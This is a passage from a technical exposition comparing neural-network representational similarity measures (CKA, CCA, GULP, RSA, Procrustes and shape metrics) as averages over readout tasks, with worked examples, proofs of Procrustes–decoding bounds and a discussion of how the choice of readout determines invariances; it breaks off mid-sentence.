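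This number depends on the task. Among targets with ‖z‖ = 1, its largest and smallest values are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X). This matrix is the symmetric part of K_XK_Y, and we can use it in place of K_XK_Y because the antisymmetric part adds nothing to zᵀK_XK_Yz.

The smallest eigenvalue makes a poor similarity score. Both layers are centered, so neither readout responds to a constant target, and the smallest eigenvalue can never exceed zero. Two identical layers score exactly zero, and so do two layers with nothing in common. (GULP's worst-case gap doesn't have this defect, because it is the largest distance between predictions and not the smallest inner product.)

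The task that produces the extreme value can still be informative. In *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025) looked for the target on which the last hidden layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, was least similar to V4, a visual area of the human brain. They used one person's brain scans and 1,000 photographs. Sorting the photographs by their target values seemed to group them by colour or by what they showed.

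To compare layers without picking a task, we can average over random targets. Rearranging the factors inside a trace, as in the derivation of GULP's formula, gives

E[zᵀK_XK_Yz] = Tr(K_XK_zK_Y), with K_z = E[zzᵀ].

The result depends on the distribution of tasks only through K_z, whose entry for inputs i and j is the average product of their target values.

The simplest choice is K_z = I, which describes isotropic tasks. The target values at different inputs are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. The average similarity becomes Tr(K_XK_Y), and the average squared distance between the two sets of predictions becomes ‖K_X − K_Y‖². We can produce isotropic tasks in quite different ways. For each input, we can draw an independent standard Gaussian number or flip a coin for +1 or −1. We can also pick one input at random, give it the value √n and give all the others 0. All three procedures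 give the same averages.

### Which costs give which measure

With isotropic tasks, the following choices of a and b reproduce four existing measures:

| Measure | a | b | Factor along a direction of variance v | How the predictions are compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | Any positive number | v/b | Normalised inner product |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 0 | 1 | Normalised inner product |
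| GULP | 1 | λ | v/(v + λ) | Distance |
| Effective number of shared dimensions | 0 | Tr(C²)/Tr(C) | v Tr(C)/Tr(C²) | Inner product |

The normalised inner product is Tr(K_XK_Y)/(‖K_X‖‖K_Y‖), the cosine of the angle between the two smoother matrices. For CKA, K_X is XXᵀ/(nb), and the constants n and b cancel in the cosine, which leaves the usual definition of CKA.

For CCA, K_X is the projection X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which keeps only the part of the target that the layer can express. Tr(K_XK_Y) is then the sum of the squared canonical correlations, and ‖K_X‖ is √p for a layer of p units. If the second layer has q units, the cosine is this sum divided by √(pq). It equals the mean squared correlation when p = q, and it is less than 1 when a narrow layer is fully contained in a wider one.

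For GULP, the average squared distance is exactly the plug-in estimate d̂².

The effective number of shared dimensions, which Giaffar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a count and not a score between 0 and 1. If each layer has equal variance along all its directions, the factor in the table is 1 and the measure counts the directions that the two layers share. Comparing a layer with itself gives the participation ratio,

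(Tr C)²/Tr(C²),

which lies between 1 and the number of directions in which the layer varies. A layer with variances 0.5 and 0.5 has a participation ratio of 2, and one with variances 0.8 and 0.2 has a ratio of 1.47. Dividing the shared count by the geometric mean of the two layers' participation ratios gives CKA, so the two measures contain the same comparison on different scales.

### The reader behind CKA

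With a = 0, the readout weights are Xᵀz/(nb). Each unit's weight is its covariance with the target, divided by b. This weight doesn't depend on the other units, so the readout doesn't correct for units that carry redundant information.

Suppose a layer has four identical dog-or-truck units and one day-or-night unit, all with the same variance. The CKA readout gives each of the four copies the full weight, so together they contribute four times as much to a dog-or-truck prediction as one unit would. A least-squares readout divides the weight among the copies, so its predictions are the same as with one copy. Ridge regression falls between the two and gets closer to least squares as λ decreases.

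*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in the matrix of inner products that CKA uses. It splits that matrix into a part from the features a layer needs for its function and a part from redundant additions. Duplicating or rescaling features preserves the layer's function but can change the weights within the first part.

The CKA reader is also the limit of a ridge reader as the penalty grows. When λ is much larger than every variance in the layer, C + λI is almost equal to λI, and the ridge weights approach Xᵀz/(nλ). A strong penalty therefore shrinks all predictions towards zero, which does not affect a cosine, and removes the correction for correlations between units.

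The gradient of the squared error at w = 0 is proportional to −Xᵀz, so one step of gradient descent from zero gives the readout weights that CKA uses. CKA therefore compares two layers by their linear readouts after one gradient step, while CCA compares them by their readouts after full training without a penalty.

### An example between CCA and CKA

The choice of penalties changes the score, as the invented layer and its stretched copy show. Along the dog-or-truck and day-or-night axes, the layer has normalised variances of 0.8 and 0.2, while the copy has 0.5 on each.

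Mean squared CCA is again 1. For CKA we can set b = 1, so the factors along the two axes are the variances. The inner product of the two layers' factors is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and their lengths are √0.68 and √0.5, so CKA is 0.86. For GULP with λ = 1/2, the invented layer has factors 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 and 0.2/0.7 = 0.286, and the stretched copy has 0.5 and 0.5. The differences are 0.115 and −0.214, so the distance is 0.24.

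The next table follows the same pair as the ridge penalty grows. The last column applies the normalised inner product to ridge readouts:

| λ | GULP distance | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Limit of large λ | 0 | 0.86 |

As λ increases, the similarity falls steadily from the CCA value to the CKA value, while the GULP distance rises and then falls. The GULP distance falls because both readouts' predictions shrink towards zero, not because the layers become more alike. GULP distances at different values of λ are therefore not on a common scale. Multiplying the distance by λ undoes the shrinkage, and the product approaches 0.42 in this example.

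Williams and colleagues proposed covering the whole range with one parameter α between 0 and 1, using G = (1 − α)C + αI, which gives CCA at α = 0 and CKA at α = 1. Apart from an overall factor that cancels in the cosine, this is ridge regression with λ = α/(1 − α), so α = 1/2 corresponds to the row for λ = 1. Kornblith and colleagues considered the same interpolation as ridge-CCA and set it aside.

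CKA is a ratio of averages over tasks. If we instead compute the cosine between the two readouts' predictions for each task and then average the cosines, we get about 0.90 for this pair with Gaussian random targets and the CKA reader, compared with a CKA of 0.86. On the dog-or-truck task, the two sets of predictions are proportional, so their cosine is 1, and the same is true of the day-or-night task. CKA is lower because it also depends on the relative size of the predictions on different tasks, and the invented layer gives larger predictions on one of these tasks than on the other, while the stretched copy gives predictions of equal size on both.

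### Keeping the CKA reader but measuring distance

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies a measure that combines CKA's readout with GULP's way of comparing predictions. The measure is the distance between the two centered matrices of inner products, each divided by the number of units in its representation. Like GULP, it is an average distance between decoded signals.

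They drop CKA's normalisation because the squared distance then has an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average at any sample size. They prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has one. The obvious estimate of the squared distance is too high on average because it includes comparisons of an input with itself and of a unit with itself, so their estimator leaves those terms out.

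Removing only part of the bias can make the estimate worse. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) found that a popular CKA estimator that corrects only for the limited sample of inputs can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when the units are also a sample.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the estimator's variance. If D is the true distance and ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q for n inputs and samples of p and q units, the variance is at most a constant times (D²ε + ε²). The rate does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. Because ε is a sum, using ten times as many images helps little when too few units are recorded, and they advise keeping the numbers of inputs and units about equal. This advice matters most for brain recordings, since every unit of an artificial network can be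 recorded. The distance has simpler statistics but depends on the overall scale of each layer, and Xiong and colleagues do not recommend it as generally better than CKA.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists more often use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008. RSA measures how different a system's responses are for every pair of inputs, then compares the resulting table of dissimilarities with a second system's table. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centering step.

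The argument is short for the most common form of RSA, which uses squared Euclidean distances. If S = XXᵀ is the matrix of inner products, the squared distance between inputs i and j is

D_ij = S_ii + S_jj − 2S_ij.

Centering D so that all its rows and columns sum to zero removes the S_ii terms, which are constant along each row, and the S_jj terms, which are constant along each column. This leaves −2 times the centered S. The factor −2 cancels in the cosine between two such matrices, so centered RSA gives exactly the same score as linear CKA and is also an average over isotropic tasks.

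People usually run RSA without the centering, which can change the score substantially. For example, if one layer's only unit gives 1, −1 and 0 on three inputs and another's gives 1, 1 and −2, the two lists are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, so the uncentered score, which is their cosine, is 1/3. The score is inflated because squared distances are never negative, so the products summed in the cosine cannot cancel. In Williams (2025), *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, a similar example with two units shows the same inflation, and no arrangement of three points in the plane can bring the uncentered score below 1/3.

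The equivalence holds when dissimilarities are compared by cosine similarity. Many studies compare their ranks instead, but Williams leaves those versions out because they are hard to analyse. The later paper *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats it as established that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance concern linear readouts, and adds that nobody intended these measures to show that two systems share a mechanism.

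### Isotropic tasks are random labels

The assumption K_z = I has two parts. The first is that the targets have equal variance at every input, so every input counts equally. Harvey and colleagues reasonably compare this to the limit on ‖z‖ in the best and worst cases. The second part, which is much stronger, is that the targets are uncorrelated across inputs. For example, the target for a dog by day then carries no information about the target for the same dog at night.

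Labelling a dataset at random produces such targets. Suppose we roll a die to assign each input to a class, and write each class as a target that is 1 for its members and 0 for the rest. Every pair of inputs has the same chance of sharing a class, so after centering, the K_z of these targets is proportional to the centered identity matrix. Because the layers are centered too, CKA is the normalised average over all such labellings. For thousands of photographs, nearly all of these labellings mix dogs and trucks without any pattern.

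The patternless part of a random labelling mostly drops out, because a readout cannot fit any part of the target that its layer cannot express. CKA is therefore less of an average over meaningless tasks than it might seem, and it gives equal weight to all the directions that the layer can express. With isotropic tasks, the four photographs have three centered distinctions of equal weight: dog or truck, day or night, and whether the photograph is one of the pair "dog by day, truck at night". The invented layer and its stretched copy cannot express the last of these linearly, so it has no effect on their score.

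Predictions are small when the labels are random. An unpenalised readout from 100 units explains only about 1% of the variance of random labels on 10,000 inputs. As the number of inputs n grows, Tr(K_XK_Y) settles at a fixed value, so the average similarity per input goes to zero. This doesn't affect CKA and CCA, because n cancels. GULP's squared distance d², however, is a sum over inputs, so d = 0.24 on 10,000 inputs means a root-mean-square gap between predictions of only 0.0024 per input on isotropic tasks. The gap can be far larger for a more structured task of the same variance, up to the worst-case value.

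In an appendix, Harvey and colleagues describe how to avoid this vanishing average. They treat a task as a random function of the input, drawn from a Gaussian process with covariance q(u, u′), which specifies how strongly the targets at inputs u and u′ vary together. K_z then has the entries q(uᵢ, uⱼ), and the average similarity per input converges to a limit that need not be zero. One example they give is

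q(u, u′) = exp(−‖u − u′‖²/2γ).

When γ is large, targets change slowly from one input to the next, and as γ goes to zero the tasks become isotropic. For photographs, however, the distance between inputs would be measured in pixel values. That distance is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing, so a useful q would need a better measure of similarity.

### Weighting the tasks differently

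In the four-photograph example, the choice of K_z can change the scores substantially. Suppose that every task combines the dog-or-truck and day-or-night distinctions in uncorrelated random amounts, with nine times as much weight on dog-or-truck. The CKA-style similarity between the invented layer and its stretched copy then rises from 0.86 to 0.97. If the weights are reversed, it falls from 0.86 to 0.82. For GULP with λ = 1/2 and the same total weight, the distance falls from 0.24 to 0.18 with the first weighting and rises to 0.29 with the reversed one. The two sets of tasks are equally far from isotropic but move the scores in opposite directions.

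Tang, Tan and Han (2026), in *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning*, prove a related result about the usefulness of a single representation. They study features that an encoder learns without labels, by keeping the k directions in which two altered versions of the same image depend most strongly on each other. Earlier guarantees for such features assumed isotropic tasks. Tang and colleagues show that the features lose nothing even when tasks are very uneven, provided the tasks favour the directions the features keep. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest task weight, the features lose at most a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the best achievable gain. This maximum loss occurs when tasks favour the discarded directions. With κ = 3, the loss can range from zero to two thirds of that gain.

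The results of Tang and colleagues also give some support to isotropic tasks as a default. When the leading directions are equally strong, features chosen by assuming isotropic tasks have a worst-case guarantee at least as good as that of any other features chosen without knowledge of the tasks. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, features chosen by assuming isotropic tasks kept most of the information needed for classes not used to choose them. Tang and colleagues do not compare pairs of networks, but the example of the four photographs supports a similar conclusion. Before worrying that real tasks are not isotropic, we should ask whether they put extra weight on the directions in which the two layers differ.

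Researchers have proposed several ways to replace isotropic tasks with more realistic ones. In *Task Priors*, Patel and Balestriero (2025) let labels follow the similarities that a pretrained network finds between images. They describe a classification task by a matrix with a 1 for each pair of inputs in the same class and 0 elsewhere. This matrix is the sum of zzᵀ over the classes, so its average over tasks plays the role of K_z. Inputs i and j share a class with probability σ(kᵢⱼ/T), where kᵢⱼ is their similarity in the pretrained network, σ is the logistic function and T is a temperature. Similar inputs are therefore likely to share a class when T is low, but this effect nearly disappears as T grows.

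Patel and Balestriero use the model to score one network at a time, and derive formulas for the mean and variance of its score over all tasks. On 8,192 images, networks with a higher mean tended to have a lower variance. EfficientNet models scored best, ahead of more modern vision transformers, but the similarities that defined the tasks also came from an EfficientNet, which may explain part of that advantage. A formal weakness of the model is that it draws each pair independently, so A can share a class with B, and B with C, while A and C are in different classes. Drawing only consistent labellings is possible but much harder.

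The "spherical task prior" in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) sounds like the assumption of isotropic tasks but is different. Each target is a weighted sum of a layer's features plus noise, and the weights, rather than the targets, have no preferred direction. Apart from the noise, K_z is then proportional to XXᵀ, so the layer's strong directions dominate the tasks. The CKA-style similarity between the invented layer and the stretched copy is 0.94 if the invented layer generates the tasks and 0.86 if the stretched copy does. A user of this prior must therefore decide which layer the tasks come from, a choice that isotropic tasks do not require.

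Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity as similarity on one task, reconstructing the input, rather than as an average over tasks. They show that in their framework this guarantees similarity on every task that is a deterministic function of the input. An average gives no such guarantee, because close agreement on many tasks can outweigh a large disagreement on one. However, two networks fail the reconstruction test if they discard different details of the input, even when no task of interest requires those details.

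In their 2025 abstract, Harvey and colleagues used tasks that each required predicting how one voxel, a small volume of tissue in a brain scan, responded to 1,000 photographs. All the voxels came from one person's V4. They compared 56 trained and untrained networks, along with scans of other people. Among the trained networks, a map of the resulting distances showed clusters similar to those on a map made with CKA. Harvey and colleagues suggest that CKA may therefore be a reasonable choice when it is unclear which tasks matter.

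The evidence for this comes from comparing two maps by eye, for one brain area. The voxels of a visual area probably respond to many features of a photograph, which would keep K_z fairly close to isotropic along the directions the networks share. A narrower collection of tasks would be a stricter test of the default.

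## What a small Procrustes distance guarantees about readouts

Harvey and colleagues recovered CKA, CCA and GULP as averages over readout tasks, but not Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance cannot be such an average, as an example with two one-unit layers shows. Let r be the correlation between the two units. Each readout can only predict multiples of its own unit, so the normalised average similarity over isotropic tasks is r², whatever the penalty on the readout. The squared Procrustes distance, with both norms set to 1, is 2 − 2|r|, which corresponds to a similarity of |r|. Other task distributions replace r² with r times a factor that changes smoothly as r passes through zero. To produce |r|, that factor would have to jump from −1 to 1 at zero.

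Procrustes distance directly measures the error that remains when a rotation of one layer's activations is used to predict the other's. Almudévar and Ortega interpret it as an estimate of the information about one layer that such a prediction fails to recover from the other. To learn what the distance implies about predicting other targets, such as class labels, we need the inequalities that Harvey and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.

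### The two bounds

The first step is to transform each layer according to the costs G of the readout:

X̃ = XG(X)^(−1/2)/√n, so that X̃X̃ᵀ = K_X,

and likewise for Y. For the CKA readout this only rescales the layer. For least squares it whitens the layer, and for ridge regression it whitens the strong directions more fully than the weak ones. The bounds involve five quantities:

- P is the Procrustes distance between X̃ and Ỹ.
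- D² = ‖K_X − K_Y‖² is the average squared distance between the two readouts' predictions over isotropic tasks.
- α and β are the traces of K_X and K_Y.
- R is the participation ratio of the difference K_X − K_Y.

Proposition 3 states that

(α + β) − √((α + β)² − RD²) ≤ P² ≤ √(RD²).

Solving for D² gives the equivalent form

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (2(α + β)P² − P⁴)/R.

The definition of R needs care. For a covariance matrix, the participation ratio is the squared trace divided by the sum of squared eigenvalues. If K_X and K_Y have equal traces, their difference has trace zero, and that formula would give R = 0 for any two layers. In their appendix, Harvey and colleagues therefore use singular values:

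R = (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ².

For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so positive and negative eigenvalues no longer cancel. The two definitions agree for covariance matrices, which have no negative eigenvalues.

When the traces are equal, R is at least 2, because the positive eigenvalues of the difference add up to some number s and the negative ones to −s. The numerator is then (2s)², and the denominator, the sum of the squared eigenvalues, is at most 2s². R equals 2 when the difference has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and it grows as the difference spreads over more directions.

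The invented layer and its stretched copy provide a check. With the CKA readout and both traces set to 1, K_X has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, and K_Y has 0.5 and 0.5 along the same directions. The differences are 0.3 and −0.3, so D² = 0.18 and R = 0.6²/0.18 = 2. The squared Procrustes distance is

P² = (√0.8 − √0.5)² + (√0.2 − √0.5)² ≈ 0.103.

The bounds on D² are then 0.103²/2 ≈ 0.005 and (4 × 0.103 − 0.103²)/2 ≈ 0.20. The true value, 0.18, is close to the upper bound.

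### The proof through quantum information

The proof starts from the closed form of Procrustes distance, P² = α + β − 2F. Here F = ‖X̃ᵀỸ‖∗ is the inner product of X̃ and ỸQ, where Q is the best rotation or reflection. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, show that F depends only on the two kernel matrices:

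F = Tr[(K_X^(1/2) K_Y K_X^(1/2))^(1/2)].

This holds because the squared singular values of X̃ᵀỸ are the eigenvalues of X̃ᵀK_YX̃, and the matrix K_X^(1/2) K_Y K_X^(1/2) has the same nonzero eigenvalues. With this expression for F, α + β − 2F is also the squared Bures distance between K_X and K_Y. The Bures distance compares tables of inner products between inputs, so it can be computed without aligning units, even when the layers have different widths.

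Physicists know F as the fidelity of two quantum states. They describe a state by a matrix with trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues, and a kernel matrix has the same properties once we set its trace to 1. Fuchs and van de Graaf (1998), in *Cryptographic Distinguishability Measures for Quantum Mechanical States*, related several measures of how well a measurement can tell two states apart. Harvey and colleagues adapt an argument behind one of these inequalities to matrices with any trace. If T = ‖K_X − K_Y‖∗ is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the difference, they obtain

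P² ≤ T ≤ √((α + β)² − 4F²).

To prove the left inequality, we can replace X̃ by K_X^(1/2) and Ỹ by K_Y^(1/2), because these have the same kernel matrices and so the same Procrustes distance. Leaving them unrotated gives the upper bound P² ≤ ‖K_X^(1/2) − K_Y^(1/2)‖², which is at most T by the Powers–Størmer inequality.

To prove the right inequality, we align the layers and flatten X̃ and ỸQ into vectors x and y, with squared lengths α and β and inner product F. The matrix xxᵀ − yyᵀ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whose absolute values add up to √((α + β)² − 4F²). Each unit has its own diagonal block in xxᵀ, and adding these blocks gives K_X. The same operation, called a partial trace, turns yyᵀ into K_Y. A partial trace cannot increase the nuclear norm, so the nuclear norm of K_X − K_Y is at most √((α + β)² − 4F²), which proves the inequality.

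Since T = D√R by the definition of R, and 2F = α + β − P², both bounds of Proposition 3 follow.

The left step also shows how close the squared Procrustes distance P² is to an average squared decoding distance. For the CKA readout, K_X^(1/2) is the smoother matrix of another readout, whose penalty G is proportional to C^(1/2). The average squared decoding distance for this second readout is at least P², and it equals P² when the two layers share their principal directions, as in the invented pair.

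### From small Procrustes distance to similar predictions

When both traces are 1, R is at least 2, and the upper bound simplifies to D ≤ √2 P. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average decoding distance.

A small Procrustes distance also limits the gap on every task. When the traces are equal, every eigenvalue of the difference is at most T/2 in absolute value, and T/2 is at most P by the right-hand inequality. For any target, the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of predictions is therefore at most P times the root-mean-square size of the target. In the invented pair, the worst gap is 0.30 and P is 0.32.

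Within this limit, two changes to a representation can have the same Procrustes distance but affect different tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives an example with two reconstructions of the same two-unit layer. Each reconstruction changes a different unit by the same amount, so by symmetry the two have the same Procrustes distance from the original, and they also have the same D². But one changes the ridge predictions only on the first of two tasks, and the other only on the second.

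Deshpande found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sparse autoencoders, which compress a layer's activations into a few active features. Adding the decoding distance to the training objective reduced that distance by 10.6% to 11.4% at matched reconstruction quality, but in every held-out group of activations, some tasks got worse. All of these comparisons refit the readout to each representation. A rotated layer is at Procrustes distance zero from the original, but a later layer with fixed weights would receive different inputs.

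A guarantee for the CKA readout may also imply little about other readouts. Suppose two layers share a direction that holds 99% of each layer's variance, and the remaining 1% lies in a private direction that the other layer lacks. With the norms set to 1, the squared Procrustes distance is only 0.02. But least squares does not depend on the scale of each direction, so mean squared CCA is 0.5, and a readout from one layer predicts a target along that layer's private direction perfectly while a readout from the other predicts none of it.

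With a ridge penalty, a small Procrustes distance P again guarantees similar readouts. The difference between the two ridge smoothers is at most 1/λ times the difference between the two trace-one kernels, so the plug-in GULP distance is at most √2 P/λ. This bound is useful for moderate λ but becomes uninformative as λ approaches zero.

### When the converse fails

The lower bound, P⁴/R ≤ D², allows D to be small while P is large if R is large. For example, suppose two layers share one direction that holds half of each layer's variance, and each layer spreads the other half evenly over 100 private directions. The squared Procrustes distance is 1, half of its maximum of 2. The difference has 200 eigenvalues of ±0.005, so R is 200 and D² is only 0.005. CKA is 0.99.

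Procrustes distance counts all the variance that the layers don't share, while D² adds up squares, which become tiny when the difference spreads over many directions. In this example, the large Procrustes distance overstates how much the layers differ for the CKA readout. That readout recovers only 0.5% of a target along any private direction, so the relative gap can't exceed 0.5% on any task. But for least squares, the two layers differ in 100 of their 101 directions.

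Harvey and colleagues ran a simulation to see how much of the region between the bounds random matrices fill. They drew pairs of 50 × 50 kernel matrices using five random procedures, which produced rank-one matrices, matrices with shared eigenvectors and noisy copies of low-rank matrices, among others. They scaled each matrix to trace 1 and sorted the pairs by R. The rank-one pairs all had R = 2, where the two distances constrain each other most closely. At high R, some pairs had a large Procrustes distance but a small decoding distance. No pair had a large decoding distance and a small Procrustes distance, because the theorem rules this out. The matrices did not come from trained networks, so the simulation shows which combinations are possible but not how often they occur in practice.

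They conclude that Procrustes distance is stricter, and say that this formalises an observation by Cloos and colleagues, who found that high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA in practical settings. The theorem doesn't establish that implication, because it limits the decoding distance and not CKA. Suppose two layers share 1,000 equally strong directions that together carry 90% of the variance, and each has one private direction with the other 10%. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.2, the Procrustes similarity is 0.9, and the squared decoding distance, D², is 0.02. But CKA is only 0.07, because the private directions are over 100 times as strong as any shared one. D² is small here only because the predictions are also small, and CKA normalises for their size.

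Harvey, Larsen and Williams derive a general lower limit on CKA, which is the squared Procrustes similarity divided by the smaller rank of the two kernel matrices. The limit is consistent with this example and guarantees very little for wide layers. In their simulations, the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three, and they warn against treating the scores as interchangeable. Cloos and colleagues' observation must therefore depend on the kinds of representations they compared.

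### Generalized shape metrics

Procrustes comparison can use readouts other than the CKA readout. Williams and colleagues define generalized shape metrics, which first transform each layer and then find the best alignment within a chosen group of rotations, reflections or reorderings of units. The distance can be the angle that remains after alignment. When the group contains all orthogonal maps, the cosine of this angle is the normalised fidelity F/√(αβ). With this group, whitening the layers first makes the distance ignore every invertible linear map, because if two layers differ by such a map, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation or reflection.

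Their parameter for moving between CCA and CKA, here called t because α already stands for a trace, controls the amount of whitening. At t = 1 there is no whitening, and the metric is the angular form of Procrustes distance. At t = 0 the whitening is complete, and the cosine of the metric is the average canonical correlation. The corresponding average over tasks gives squared correlations, so the two differ as |r| and r² do for single units.

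Williams and colleagues give two formulas for partial whitening, which agree at the endpoints but not in between. The formula in their supplement, written here with the covariance matrix C, is

X̃ ∝ X((1 − t)C + tI)^(−1/2).

This is again the ridge readout with λ = t/(1 − t). Their supplement uses XᵀX instead of C, which divides the implied penalty by n. With 10,000 inputs, t = 0.5 then gives λ = 0.0001 instead of 1.

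The formula in the main text of Williams and colleagues instead multiplies X by tI + (1 − t)(XᵀX)^(−1/2), a weighted average of no whitening and full whitening. With C again in place of XᵀX, the implied readout recovers a direction of variance v in proportion to (t√v + 1 − t)². As v approaches zero, this factor approaches (1 − t)², whereas the ridge factor v/(v + λ) approaches zero. The main-text formula therefore keeps very weak directions that a ridge readout would mostly ignore. It also still requires inverting XᵀX, so it does not handle singular covariance matrices, although handling them is one of the reasons they give for setting t above zero.

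The table shows both versions for the invented layer and its stretched copy, with C scaled to trace 1:

| t | Readout implied by the supplement's formula | Angle, supplement's formula | Angle, main-text formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least squares | 0° | 0° |
| 0.5 | Ridge regression with λ = 1 | 13.5° | 7.6° |
| 1 | CKA readout | 18.4° | 18.4° |

The angle satisfies the triangle inequality, but 1 minus its cosine does not. Williams and colleagues tested 1 minus the cosine at t = 1 and found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image classifiers compared at an early layer. Clustering the brain regions by the angle also gave a different tree from clustering them by 1 minus the cosine.

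More whitening also requires more data. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the metrics that were invariant to more transformations needed more inputs to reach a stable value. With too few inputs, moving t towards zero to ignore stretches may produce an alignment that fits only the sample.

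## How a different reader changes which representations count as the same

The readouts so far were all linear, with either no penalty on the weights or a penalty on their squared size. Another reader might try to use as few units as possible, or use nonlinear predictors. The choice of reader determines which transformations of a layer leave the predictions unchanged, and one short argument is enough to find them in every case.

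### From the reader to the invariance group

A reader has a predictive family V, which is a set of functions f that turn activation vectors into predictions, and a penalty Ω(f) on those functions. For each task, the optimal readout from a layer φ is the f in V that minimises

E[loss of f(φ(x))] + λΩ(f).

When an invertible map T transforms the layer, f∘T⁻¹ makes the same predictions from the new layer as f made from the old one, for every f in V. If the functions f∘T⁻¹ together make up exactly the family V, and each has the same penalty as the corresponding f, then the minimisation on the new layer is over the same predictions, with the same penalties, as before. If the solution is also unique, the optimal predictions are the same on every task, so T does not change any measure that depends only on those predictions.

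*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) applies this argument to logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) with a penalty on the squared weights. As with ridge regression, rotating the inputs rotates the optimal weights and leaves the predictions unchanged. Ng's inputs were the features of a dataset, but the argument also applies to a layer's activations.

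The rule gives the following results for five readers:

| Reader | Penalty | Transformations it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | None | All invertible linear maps |
| Ridge regression | Sum of squared weights | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear with an L1 penalty | Sum of absolute weights | Reordering units and flipping their signs |
| Kernel ridge regression | A norm that depends on the kernel | Maps that leave the kernel unchanged |
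| Unrestricted predictors | None | All invertible maps, linear or not |

For the three linear readers, if an invertible matrix A transforms the representation, replacing the weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same predictions as before. The new readout is still linear, so only a penalty on the weights can make the two representations count as different. If the reader also has an unpenalized intercept, adding a constant vector to the representation makes no difference either. With unrestricted predictors, even a badly scrambled layer counts as the same as the original if the scrambling can be undone, so few differences between layers are left to compare.

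The rule identifies transformations to which a measure must be invariant, but the measure may be invariant to others too. CKA, for instance, is invariant to uniform scaling because it normalises the predictions.

The training procedure can also act as a penalty. A multilayer network could undo a stretch of its input, but gradient descent may not find the weights that do so. Ng lists networks trained by backpropagation only as rotationally invariant, provided their initial weights have no preferred direction. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) similarly proves that when a single layer is trained from zero weights with the logistic loss and no penalty, rotating the inputs rotates the whole path of the weights during training.

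### A reader that prefers few units

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. A linear map preserves this penalty only if it maps the set of weight vectors whose absolute values add up to at most 1 onto itself. With two units, this set is a diamond with corners at ±1 on each axis. The map must send corners to corners, so it can only reorder the units and flip their signs.

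Rotating the invented layer of four photographs by 45 degrees changes the predictions of a readout with an L1 penalty but not those of ridge regression. Before the rotation, the readout that predicts the dog-or-truck targets exactly has a weight of 0.5 on unit 1 and 0 on unit 2. Afterward, it has two weights of size 0.35. The sum of squares is 0.25 in both cases, but the sum of absolute values rises from 0.5 to 0.71. With an L1 penalty of strength 1, the optimal predictions therefore fall from ±0.75 to ±0.65. Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts ±0.8 from both layers.

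The difference can be much larger when labelled examples are scarce. Ng considered problems in which the label depends only on whether one of p features exceeds a threshold. Every rotationally invariant learner needs at least on the order of p/ε training examples to reach an error rate of ε on at least one such problem. Ng proved that logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with p. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the error with the L1 penalty stayed low even with 1,000 features. With the squared penalty, it rose quickly towards 50%, the error rate of guessing.

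If one layer has a unit devoted to a concept and a rotated copy of the layer spreads the concept over 1,000 units, GULP and CKA treat the two layers as identical. But the first layer may be far more useful to a reader trained with an L1 penalty on 100 labelled examples.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) gives a general explanation for the disadvantage. A rotationally invariant learner has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem, so it cannot do better on the version in which a single unit encodes the target.

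Such a learner also uses a layer only through inner products, as *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) points out. In its example, each input has a single nonzero coordinate, and the sign of that coordinate is the label. A learner that has seen half as many examples as there are coordinates has missed at least half of the coordinates. If a test input's nonzero coordinate is one of those missed, its inner product with every training input is zero whether the label is positive or negative, so the learner can only guess.

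CKA, GULP and Procrustes distance depend on the activations only through their inner products, so we can compute them from the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ alone. A measure built on L1 readouts would need the activations themselves, because we cannot tell from XXᵀ which directions belong to single units.

### The Uniform Kernel Prober

Kernel ridge regression keeps the squared penalty but allows nonlinear predictions. A kernel k(u, v) is a function that scores how similar two activation vectors are. The readout predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

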